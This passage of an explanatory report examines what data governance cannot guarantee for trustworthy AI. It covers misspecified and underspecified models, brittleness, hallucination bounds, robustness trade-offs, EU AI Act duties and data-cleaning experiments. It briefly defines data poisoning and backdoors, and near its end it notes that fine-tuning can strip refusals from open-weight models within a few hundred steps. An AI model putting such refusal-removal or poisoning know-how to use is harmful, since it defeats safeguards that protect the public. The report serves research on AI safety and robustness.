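# The limits of data governance for trustworthy AI: misspecified models, brittleness and adversarial manipulation

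## What data governance covers and where a model can still fail

Data governance is the set of rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to control the origin, quality, labelling, documentation, access and use of its data. Banks and hospitals needed it long before machine learning. Ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer, but a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, so a fault in the examples can become a fault in the model. Trustworthy AI is AI whose behaviour justifies relying on it for a stated use. It requires good data, but whether good data are enough depends on what else goes into the model.

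Suppose a hospital wants to find the patients who will most need extra care next year and have a nurse call each of them every week. It has room for 500. It plans to train a model on past records, use it to score every patient, and enrol the 500 with the highest scores.

### The life of one dataset

The hospital starts by collecting five years of admissions, laboratory results, prescriptions and bills from its systems. Someone has to decide which patients to include, and that choice matters because people who stay away from hospitals leave few records. Provenance documents where each value came from and how it was changed. It shows, for example, that one blood result came from the hospital's own laboratory and another from a contractor, and which script converted both to the same unit. Labelling gives each past patient the answer the model should learn to predict. The hospital chooses the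 patient's total bills in the following year, because the finance department has an exact figure for everyone.

Quality checks then screen for gaps, duplicates and impossible values. Documentation describes the dataset's contents and purpose for people who were not involved in collecting it. Access rules set who may open the records and for what purpose, and retention rules set how long the hospital keeps them.

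The quality check comes closest of these steps to producing a number. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards organisation, defines 18 metrics, each with a measurement method and a worked example. They are completeness, reliability, redundancy, accuracy, timeliness, consistency, integrity, uniqueness, precision, availability, coverage, lineage, anonymity, label quality, traceability, confidentiality, measurement bias and representation bias. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, sorts them more simply by whether the data are sound, whether people can access and trace them, whether they treat groups evenly, and whether they protect the people in them.

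Most of the formulas are fractions. Completeness is the number of values present divided by the number expected, so a table of five pump readings with five required fields each and three blanks scores 22/25, or 88%. Label quality is the share of checked labels that agree with a "gold standard" of expert-validated answers. The anonymity formula estimates the risk that an outsider picks out the right person as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group of people who share the same identifying details.

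ETSI tried eight of the metrics on an extract from the 1994 US census. The extract has 32,561 training records, and researchers use it to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Metric | What ETSI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4,262 missing cells out of 455,854 | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | 24 pairs of identical records | 99.93% |
| Consistency | Violations of two logical rules (none) | 100% |
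| Label quality | Correct income labels among 153 records | 100% |
| Coverage | Racial categories present, out of five | 100% |
| Representation bias | High earners: 10.9% of women, 30.6% of men | Ratio of 0.36 |
| Anonymity | Smallest group with the same age, race, sex and country: one person | 100% risk |
| Confidentiality | Sensitive fields with encryption or masking (none) | 0% |

The bottom rows show the value of such checks, since anyone planning to publish this dataset or train on it would now know that it exposes people. The perfect scores need more careful interpretation. For label quality, ETSI checked only the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, whose income must therefore also be above $50,000. They make up less than half a per cent of the records, and their labels are the easiest to check. ETSI did not check the other labels, and it concedes that true accuracy is often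 impossible to calculate for such data without an outside source such as tax records. The 100% coverage score is also weak evidence, because one record from each of the five categories would have been enough to earn it. The ratio of 0.36 is far below the 0.8 that analysts commonly treat as a warning sign, but it cannot show whether the sample is skewed or accurately reflects what women earned in 1994.

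ETSI's other case, simulated sensor readings from 100 aircraft engines, scored almost perfectly. Its 100% accuracy score is based on checking that 192 readings from one sensor in one engine were all within three standard deviations of their own average, so a sensor that always read one degree too high would also have passed.

ETSI concludes that assessing data quality is "not a mechanical process" and that the result depends on intended use and on outside information. The formulas score a dataset or the system that stores it, not a model that somebody later trains on it. One partial exception is ETSI's worked example for representation bias, which counts the decisions of a tool that screens job applicants. A hospital could get full marks on all 18 formulas and still not know how its risk score will behave.

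### From the dataset to the score

Training, in its simplest form, is a search. Write xᵢ for what the hospital knows about past patient i, and yᵢ for the label, here next year's bills. The hospital picks a family F of possible models, for example all weighted sums of the patient's measurements, and looks for the model f in F that makes the average error smallest:

(1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over all n patients, and the loss, L, is a rule for how much each wrong prediction counts. Except in the simplest families, no formula gives the answer directly, so a training procedure starts from an initial model, often a random one, and improves it in small steps. The hospital then tries the result on a held-out test, a set of patients it kept out of training but drew from the same population, called the training distribution. After that, it starts using the score on new patients.

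Data governance covers some of these ingredients better than others. It covers the xᵢ most fully. It covers the yᵢ only partly, because a check can establish that every bill is correct, but whether bills were the right thing to predict is a decision about the goal. The family F, the loss L and the training procedure fall outside data governance as ordinarily understood, because the hospital can change all of them without touching a record. Governance has some control over the inputs in use, since a format check can run on new patients' records as well as old ones. It has no control over who falls ill next year, or over what people do once they know that a score exists.

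### How the score can go wrong

The decision to predict bills is an example of **misspecification**, a mismatch between what the designers want and the target, objective or family of models they gave the system. The hospital wants to know how much care patients need, but it has the model predict cost, which is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. A sick patient who lives far away and skips appointments costs little, so a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank her low. Auditors have documented this mismatch in a real cost-based score. The labels match the finance department's ledger exactly, and five more years of error-free bills would only make the model better at predicting bills. The family of models can also be misspecified. If two drugs are harmless separately and dangerous together, a model that adds up each drug's separate contribution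 cannot represent the danger, however many patients the hospital adds to the data.

Suppose the hospital corrects the target by having doctors judge each past patient's need. It trains two models from different random starting points, and they do equally well on the held-out test. One relies mainly on kidney function. The other relies on the hour at which a doctor ordered the blood test, because doctors order tests at three in the morning when they are worried about a patient. In the old records, both signals produce nearly the same ranking. Then the hospital moves all routine tests to the night shift, and the second model becomes useless while the first still works as before. This is **underspecification**, where the data and objective allow many models that perform equally well on the held-out test but differently in use. The records were accurate and the target was right, but nothing in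 the procedure favoured the model the hospital would have wanted.

**Brittleness** is a large loss of performance after a change in the input that should not matter, with no attacker involved. Suppose the contractor starts to report a blood value in a different unit. The patient's blood is the same, but the number is many times larger and the score jumps. Data governance helps here, because a check on units at the point of entry would catch the change. It would probably not catch a new ward clerk who writes "heart failure" where her predecessor wrote "HF". A distribution shift, by contrast, is a difference between the cases met in use and the training distribution. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the new patients really are different, and there is no particular reason to expect a model trained on adults to be right about them.

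An **adversarial input** is one that somebody chooses in order to make a trained model fail. For example, a department that wants more nursing hours might learn which diagnosis codes push a patient into the top 500 and add them generously, with each code defensible on its own. This can happen even when the training data is flawless, because the attack comes after training. In data poisoning, someone places chosen examples in the training data to change what the model does. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Provenance and access rules are a natural defence against poisoning but do very little against the extra diagnosis codes. *Trustworthy AI* (Singh, Vatsa and Ratha, 2021) uses the phrase "brittleness to minor adversarial changes", which combines accidental failures with attacks. It helps to keep the two separate,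 because a fix for accidents may do nothing against someone who deliberately looks for a weak spot.

The last kind of failure is hard to illustrate with a weighted-sum score, so suppose the hospital replaces the score with a foundation model, a model that a developer has trained on broad data for adaptation to many uses. The hospital then fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains it further, on a few thousand of its own discharge summaries, all accurate and approved by a doctor. Suppose the model then begins to play down symptoms when patients write to it, although none of the summaries do so. That would be **emergent behaviour**, which nobody designed and which a reader could not have found by going through the training examples one by one. Much of data governance relies on such record-by-record inspection, which is unsuited to detecting emergent behaviour.

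Real failures will not always fit into just one of these classes. For example, the department's coding trick works best on a model that relies too heavily on codes, and underspecification may have produced that reliance. The classes are still useful because each calls for a different repair.

### What the official frameworks require

European policy has never treated data as the whole of the matter. In 2019 an expert group that the European Commission had set up published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, go through them:

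- human oversight, so that people can step in when a system decides
- technical robustness and safety, so that people can depend on the system
- privacy and data governance, which covers the lawful and open handling of data
- transparency about how a system reaches its decisions
- fairness, which rules out discrimination and asks for access for everyone
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability, through audits and redress

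Data governance is thus half of one of the seven items, and robustness is a separate item. Singh and colleagues reproduce the sub-headings, which put data quality, integrity and access under data governance, and resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy and reliability under robustness. The two categories overlap slightly, since McCormack and Bendechache's summary lists the requirement that training data be accurate under technical robustness.

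The EU AI Act made much of this binding for systems it classes as high-risk, and it covers data separately in Article 10. The European Commission's *Article 10*, an online copy of the text as amended to 27 July 2026, requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the intended purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, a law firm's copy of one of the Act's explanatory passages, shows that the legislators meant this to include labels. The data must also take account of the setting in which people will use the system, which is relevant to distribution shift. For example, a hospital that serves farming villages should not rely only on records from a city clinic. Providers must look for bias with special care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. This would happen with the risk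 score, because patients with a nurse may stay healthier and run up smaller bills, and the next year's training data would then make them look as if they had never needed one.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* names data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against. Some measures that would count towards compliance have nothing to do with data. The engineering guide *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* lists software containers, which give a model the same isolated environment wherever it runs. According to the guide, the Act does not clearly define accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal challenges and shortcomings in the provisions.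 Technical feasibility is a harder problem than the wording. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2023) judged that methods for securing AI models have limits, that providers can often compensate with safeguards elsewhere in the system, and that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems built on emerging technology. That assessment is three years old, but it shows that the Commission's researchers did not expect well-kept data alone to satisfy Article 15.

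Neither article binds anyone yet. The amending regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to a law firm's notice, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the regulation, shows that it postpones the high-risk duties and entered into force on 27 July. Future of Life Institute's *Article 15* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, and 2 August 2028 for those that fall under the product laws in Annex I. If the hospital's score is high-risk at all, its deadline depends on which annex covers it.

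### Narrow and broad definitions

How many of the failures above fall outside data governance depends partly on the term's definition, which the law has not settled. The compliance guide *Data Governance* notes that Article 10 lists practices without defining the term comprehensively, and proposes a broad definition covering every method for managing data throughout their life cycle.

Narrowly defined, data governance covers the quality and handling of data. ETSI's metrics fit this definition. So does iTeh's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context*, a catalogue entry for a European technical report, which offers developers and auditors quality criteria for training, validation and testing datasets. The hospital meets this standard because its bills are correct, complete and secure. Choosing bills as the target was a mistake, but under this definition it was not a failure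 of data governance.

A broad definition of data governance also covers assumptions about what the data measure, and Article 10 partly adopts it. The article requires "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. Someone at the hospital would have to write down that next year's bills stand for next year's need, and a nurse who read that could object. Under this definition, the proxy target is a failure of data governance. However, a provider can write down a false assumption and do nothing more about it. Article 10 also mentions "the relevant design choices". This seems to mean choices about the data, since the clause concerns practices for datasets, though a generous reading could include the model family and the loss.

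Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, make the strongest case for putting data first. They argue that many failures blamed on algorithms begin in the composition and governance of training data, and that robustness failures often reflect narrow or poorly curated examples. Part of their evidence is that image classifiers lost accuracy on a newly collected test set that closely resembled the original. This result fits the opposite view about as well as theirs. The data may have been too narrow, or the training may have produced a model that relied on the wrong features of adequate data. Only an experiment that changes either the data or the training while holding the other fixed can decide between these explanations. Yalta and Yalta partly concede this when they call robustness a property of data and model together. Under their proposal, regulators would cap the risk of a training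 mixture and set bounds on the weight of each category of data. The proposal deliberately leaves model architecture and training procedure unrestricted, though both contributed to the hospital's failures.

The broader the definition of data governance, the fewer failures lie outside it. If it covers every decision that affects a model, then every bad model is a failure of data governance, and an organisation learns nothing when an auditor tells it that its data governance is sound. If the definition covers only origin, quality, labelling, documentation, access and use, researchers can test claims about data governance by holding those things fixed and observing what still goes wrong. The proxy target is the case whose classification depends on the definition. The department's coding trick and the model that relied on the hour of the blood test fall outside data governance on either definition,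 though more varied training data might well have made both less damaging.

The evidence on these questions comes from several kinds of work, each supporting a different kind of conclusion. A mathematical proof can establish that no dataset, however large or clean, settles a certain question, but only under its assumptions, and someone still has to check whether a real hospital meets them. An experiment that changes only the data, the training or the inputs can identify a cause, at least for the models and datasets tested. Records of systems in use show that a failure reached real people, and sometimes how many, but they seldom isolate the cause, because the target, the data and the circumstances may all have contributed. A stress test evaluates a model on inputs designed to check a required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. It can prove that a fault exists, but a pass shows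 only that those particular inputs did not reveal one.

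## What mathematical results say that data cannot settle

Halbert White, an economist at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what happens when the amount of data grows without limit but the family of models cannot represent the truth, as with the two drugs that are dangerous only together. He published this work as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* in *Econometrica* (volume 50, issue 1, 1982).

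### The best wrong model

Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a statistical model, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the true process belongs to the chosen family of models, then under ordinary conditions the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. White showed that the estimates still converge to a well-defined limit when the true process lies outside the family. Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this limit as the best approximation to the truth. Here the best approximation is the member of the family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) over cases drawn from the true process, where p is a case's probability under the true process and q is its probability under the model. When the model is a curve with normally distributed errors of fixed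 size, the best approximation is the curve with the smallest average squared error.

Suppose that y is exactly x², that the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the analyst fits a straight line a + bx. There is no noise and no wrong label. With unlimited data, training minimises

∫₀¹ (x² − a − bx)² dx

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives b = 1 and a = −1/6, so the best line is x − 1/6. On a held-out test from the same interval, its error never exceeds 1/6, and it accounts for about 94% of the variance in y. At x = 2, however, it predicts 1.83, while the true value is 4. Adding another million points between 0 and 1 would not change the line.

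Data from a different range would change the best-fitting line. If the points were spread evenly between 0 and 2, the line would be 2x − 2/3, which predicts 3.33 at x = 2. This supports the EU AI Act's requirement that data suit the setting of use. But the model is still a straight line, and at x = 3 it predicts 5.33 when the true value is 9. If the analyst adds an x² term, three noise-free points recover the curve exactly.

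White notes that estimates from a misspecified model may still be right for particular quantities of interest. For example, the line x − 1/6 gives the correct average of y. White also constructed tests that use the data to detect misspecification. In the example, the curve lies above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, a pattern that becomes easy to see with more points. Data can therefore show that a model family is wrong, even though they cannot correct it. Someone has to check for this, and routine significance tests are not a substitute, because White showed that they are invalid when the model is misspecified.

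The same thing happens with text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of trigram models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s and predict each word from the two before it. Suppose the prompts are "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the only possible answers are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model has to treat them identically. If it gives "her mind" a probability of q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, which averages to one half whatever q is. No amount of error-free training text would lower that error rate. A model that uses more of the preceding words would do better, but Kalai and colleagues note that the data needed for models of this type grows exponentially with the number of words. A wider family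 of models may also contain many that fit the data equally well.

### Many models that fit equally well

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. They use a textbook model that divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

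dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate at which the disease spreads from infected to susceptible people, and D is the average number of days a person is infectious. D'Amour and colleagues generated the data from these equations, so the family of models was known to be correct. They then estimated β and D from infections observed early in the epidemic.

At that stage almost everybody is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation reduces to dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early counts determine that difference and nothing else about the two parameters. Two diseases can therefore look the same at first and turn out very differently:

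| | β = 0.3, D = 10 | β = 0.6, D = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 a day | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a day |
| Early doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| People each early case infects (βD) | 3 | 1.5 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 30% | 6% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 58% |

The standard formula for the peak share of people infected at once is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD). In a city of a million people, the two forecasts give peaks of 300,000 and 63,000, and a hospital could not tell from its early case counts which one to prepare beds for. D'Amour and colleagues plot two forecasts that are even further apart, with peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which one the fitting procedure produced depended on the value of D at which it started its search, a choice few people would regard as an assumption about the disease.

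The argument relies on an approximation. Once 1% of the population has caught the disease, growth has slowed to 0.197 a day in one case and 0.194 in the other, so perfect counts could in principle separate them, but real case counts are not nearly good enough. The curves eventually diverge, but by then the forecast has lost much of its value. Other kinds of data do help. D'Amour and colleagues describe how epidemiologists use studies of the virus in patients to estimate D, and surveys of who meets whom to estimate β. If clinicians find that patients are infectious for ten days, β must be 0.3, which resolves the ambiguity. Nobody would learn this from a quality check on the case counts, even if the counts were complete, accurate and up to date.

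Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so ambiguity of this kind is normal for them. D'Amour and colleagues study it in a random-feature model, a simplified network for which they can calculate the errors. It computes

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx)

where W is a matrix of random numbers that training never touches, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training chooses only the weights θ. The correct answer is a linear function of x, without noise. When the network has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, some choice of θ fits every example perfectly, and usually many do. The procedure takes the smallest such θ.

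Suppose two networks are built on independent draws of W and then trained. D'Amour and colleagues let the number of examples, the number of neurons and the dimension of the inputs all go to infinity in fixed proportions. In that limit the two networks have indistinguishable error on the training distribution, but their predictions differ from each other almost as much as that level of error permits. As a result, each network has its own weakness. For a particular matrix W₀, one can construct a small constant shift that, when added to every input, roughly triples the error of the network built on W₀ but hardly affects a network built on an independent W.

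Cleaner data would not help, since the labels are already exact, but more data might. The proof assumes a fixed ratio of examples to network size, so it does not show what would happen if the same network received far more examples. It also concerns a network whose first layer stays random, which is not how engineers train networks in practice. D'Amour and colleagues' experiments on fully trained networks are better evidence about networks trained in the usual way.

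Retraining can distinguish underspecification from the misspecification that White studied. Refitting the straight line on fresh points from the same interval gives almost the same wrong line every time, but an underspecified procedure can return a model with different faults on every run, even from identical data.

### False statements from error-free text

Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which is good at predicting its training text must generate falsehoods at a certain rate, even when every statement in that text is true. In this setting, the falsehoods cannot be due to errors in the training text, which are a common explanation for false statements by language models.

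The argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as a person's birthday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a person's birthday that appears nowhere else in it. The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method, estimates the chance that the next draw from a source will be something new as the share of the sample that consists of things seen exactly once. So about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would give a person's birthday that the training text does not contain.

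The argument then assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability also occur in natural text with that probability on average. Such a model cannot put all its probability on statements from the training text, because new statements keep appearing in natural text. It has to leave about 20% for unseen birthdays. But the training text doesn't distinguish an unseen person's correct birthday from the 364 wrong dates, so almost all of that 20% goes to false statements.

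Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

rate of false statements ≥ M − miscalibration − 300·(number of facts)/(number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by n, the number of training documents. The third term is tiny for facts such as citations, which have an enormous number of plausible fakes. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless there, although birthdays are the example that explains it best.

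Kalai and colleagues repaired this in 2025. Their version also includes prompts, as well as the answer "I don't know", which earlier work had left out. If s is the share of training examples whose question receives an actual answer exactly once, and each question has at least E wrong answers, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays E is 364. With s = 20%, a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million examples the guarantee drops to about 8%, because the third term is still large. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that does no worse than about 20%, so with plenty of text the bound is close to the best possible.

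Kalai and colleagues derive the result from a general link between generating statements and classifying them as valid or invalid. Any language model can be used as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it more than some threshold probability. They show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the classifier's error rate on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, minus some correction terms. When the text has no pattern that separates true statements from false ones, the classifier does badly, and the model therefore generates many errors.

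Calibration is a plausible assumption because ordinary training encourages it. The usual loss penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that occurs. If the total probability of the statements to which a model gives high probability differs from their share of the training distribution, rescaling that probability to match would reduce the loss, so training has not finished. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This evidence is only suggestive, since calibration on four options is a different property from calibration over everything a model might write.

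Cleaner text cannot lower the bound, because the theorem already assumes perfect text. More text can still lower M, which is a fraction of documents, even though Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of entities appears exactly once, however large the dataset gets. If the k-th most common fact had a frequency proportional to 1/k², a hundred times more text would cut M by a factor of about ten. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, address a gap in the original proof, whose bound became vacuous for a very large corpus unless Kalai and Vempala added a further assumption. They call a model's tendency to produce statements outside its training text "innovation", and prove that a model with this tendency will very probably produce falsehoods too, whether or not it is calibrated. They conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate the errors once a model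 innovates. The error rate could still keep falling without ever reaching zero.

The proofs also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This excludes arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. Kalai and Vempala say there is no statistical reason for errors there, or for errors about facts that appear many times, which covers most published articles. In Das and Srivastava's version, a "fact" is any statement the source could have produced, so a true sentence that could never occur in Wikipedia counts as false for a model trained on Wikipedia.

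The composition of the data does matter. Miao and Kearns (2025) showed this in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, the first experimental test of the bound. They trained simple models on sets of 10,000 statements about films and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the models' rate of false statements rose from about zero to about 50%. They also fine-tuned larger language models on biographies and repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases as little as 5%. The repetition made the models overconfident about things they had seen, which is a form of miscalibration, and reduced false statements by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations. A uniqueness metric like ETSI's would count those repeats as faults.

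None of this means that a finished product must make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a fixed table of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but the theorem does not apply to it because it is a very poor model of natural text. Developers can push a real model some way in this direction after its initial training, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never scored worse. They propose telling the model in the question that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. With t = 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90%. This would change how people score models without changing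 the training data.

### What robustness costs

An attacker can often make a classifier fail by changing its input so slightly that a person would not notice. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) calculates how much good data is needed to prevent such failures in a simple case.

Each example has d measurements. The examples of one class scatter around a point θ and those of the other class around −θ. A typical coordinate of θ has size 1, and the noise on each measurement is on the order of the fourth root of d. With d = 10,000, the noise is roughly ten times the signal. Even so, a single labelled example is enough to classify 99% of new cases correctly. The classifier uses that example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Most of the weights are badly off, but the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 weighted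 measurements.

An attacker who may change each measurement by up to ε can prevent the cancellation by pushing every measurement toward the wrong answer, so that the errors in the weights add up. The classifier can withstand this only if each weight is fairly accurate on its own, and averaging over n examples shrinks the error in a weight only by a factor of √n. For a fixed ε, the classifier needs on the order of √d examples, or around a hundred here, ignoring constants. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected error under attack is close to one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

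Unlike the earlier results, this one implies that more data can, at least in principle, make a classifier robust. The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second case, in which every measurement is either +1 or −1. If the classifier must be a weighted sum, robustness again takes many more examples. But if it first rounds each measurement back to +1 or −1, it undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. In their tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, a rounding step greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it made no significant difference. Without rounding, their CIFAR-10 network reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary test images and 47% under attack, although it had learned to classify the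 training images correctly even under attack. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) likewise reports that the number of examples needed for robustness depends on the distribution, and covers several techniques for narrowing the gap between that number and the number needed for ordinary accuracy. Robust models may also need many parameters, according to later work cited in the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023).

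Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a case in which no amount of data resolves the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. Many weak features are each shifted towards the label by a tiny amount, η, which is much smaller than their noise. Averaged together, the weak features predict the label more than 99% of the time. But an attacker who can change each feature by 2η can reverse these shifts, making the average wrong more than 99% of the time. A change of 2η is too small to flip the strong feature.

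Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most e has an accuracy under attack of at most 19e. The factor of 19 is 0.95/0.05, and it comes from the inputs on which the strong feature and the weak ones disagree. Without an attacker, these inputs make up about 5% of cases, and the weak features are nearly always right on them. A classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong on at most about a fifth of them, so it has to follow the weak features on at least four fifths. Under attack, disagreements make up about 95% of cases and look the same to the classifier, but now the strong feature is right. The classifier follows it on at most a fifth of them, so its accuracy is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attacker.

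More examples of the same kind do not remove this choice, because even the most accurate classifier possible is fragile. A better measurement would help. If the strong feature agreed with the label 99% of the time, a classifier that relied on it alone would be 99% accurate, with or without an attack. The theorem therefore limits what a larger dataset can do, but it is a much weaker objection to measuring something more reliable.

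It is unclear how far the trade-off extends beyond this construction. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes, in effect, that no classifier is both very accurate and robust, and that human vision seems to count against this for ordinary images. They reply that today's models may depend on fragile features even where better ones exist. On real images, they found that training on attacked inputs improved ordinary accuracy when examples were scarce and reduced it when they were plentiful. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into the ordinary error and a boundary error, which comes from cases that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the dividing line for an attacker to push them across. Its training method lets a designer adjust the balance between the two,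 and was the basis of the winning entry among about 2,000 submissions to a 2018 competition. There is also some evidence that the conflict is milder when nobody is attacking. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that pushing a model towards the behaviour its users need does not have to reduce accuracy on the held-out test.

### How often the worst case arises

A lower bound on error or a proof that a harmful shift exists does not establish how often the harmful case will occur in practice. D'Amour and colleagues used W₀ to construct a shift that would damage the network built on it. A new blood analyser would also shift a hospital's inputs, but nobody designs analysers to exploit the random numbers behind a risk score, and in a high-dimensional space a shift in an arbitrary direction will usually have little overlap with the most harmful one. An attacker would look for the most harmful shift,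 but how often anyone attacks a hospital's score depends on people and incentives, which the theorems do not model.

The language-model bound does contain a rate, but that rate depends on what people ask. Kalai and colleagues assume that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. A service that mostly receives questions about Einstein would rarely be asked about a fact that appears only once in its training text, while one that answers questions about private individuals would be asked about such facts constantly. Kalai and Vempala warn that even for a known set of questions, calibration over facts may be intractable to measure because there are so many ways to state the same fact. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that the probability of a false answer matters more in practice than the number of inputs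 that could produce one, and proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make this probability negligible. The proof does not show whether anyone could realistically obtain both the data and the algorithm, so the size of the problem in any given system still has to be measured.

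## Experiments that clean or select the training data

Researchers can measure what data work achieves by training models that differ only in their data and comparing the results. Some of these comparisons are the best evidence for data governance, including one in which careful selection of the training text succeeded where repairs after training had repeatedly failed.

### Wrong labels and varied images

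*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) did much to establish the case for data work. In the study, an algorithm flagged suspicious labels in the test sets of ten widely used datasets, and human reviewers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to rank image models. Errors at this rate can change which model looks better. If the labels were corrected and the originally mislabelled images made up a slightly larger share of the test set, a small network, ResNet-18, would beat the larger ResNet-50, which wins on the original test.

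Tests of language models have the same problem. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) re-checked questions from a popular test covering 57 subjects and estimated that about 6.5% of the test's questions contained errors. In virology, 57% of the questions checked had errors. Better labels would make such tests more informative, but the tests would still cover familiar kinds of cases.

The other finding concerns CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP kept much more of its accuracy on sketches and unusual photographs than models trained on ImageNet did, but it differed from them in several ways, so the cause was unclear. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, tested five explanations: the amount of data, its variety, the use of captions in training,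 the use of text at test time, and the loss function. In one experiment, they recovered the original captions of ImageNet photographs and trained a model on them the way CLIP was trained. The model was hardly more robust than an ordinary ImageNet model. They concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause and that the other four factors contributed little or nothing. Experiments like this can show whether the data or the training is responsible, and this one supports Yalta and Yalta's view that the data come first.

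Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) took the idea further in *DataComp*, a competition that fixes the training code and computing budget and lets entrants change only the data. A model trained on their own best selection beat OpenAI's CLIP of the same size by 3.7 percentage points on ImageNet. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on photographs alone and found that a good part of CLIP's success on drawings had come from drawings in its training data. Varied data seem to improve robustness largely by including cases that would otherwise be unfamiliar to the model, so someone has to anticipate which cases will come up.

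### Removing a field of knowledge

Anyone can download an open-weight language model and alter it. If its developer trained it to refuse dangerous questions, a user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, usually within a few hundred steps (small updates to the model). In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would withstand more fine-tuning if it had never learned the dangerous material. They chose biology that might help someone make a weapon, and measured the model's knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless stand-in questions.

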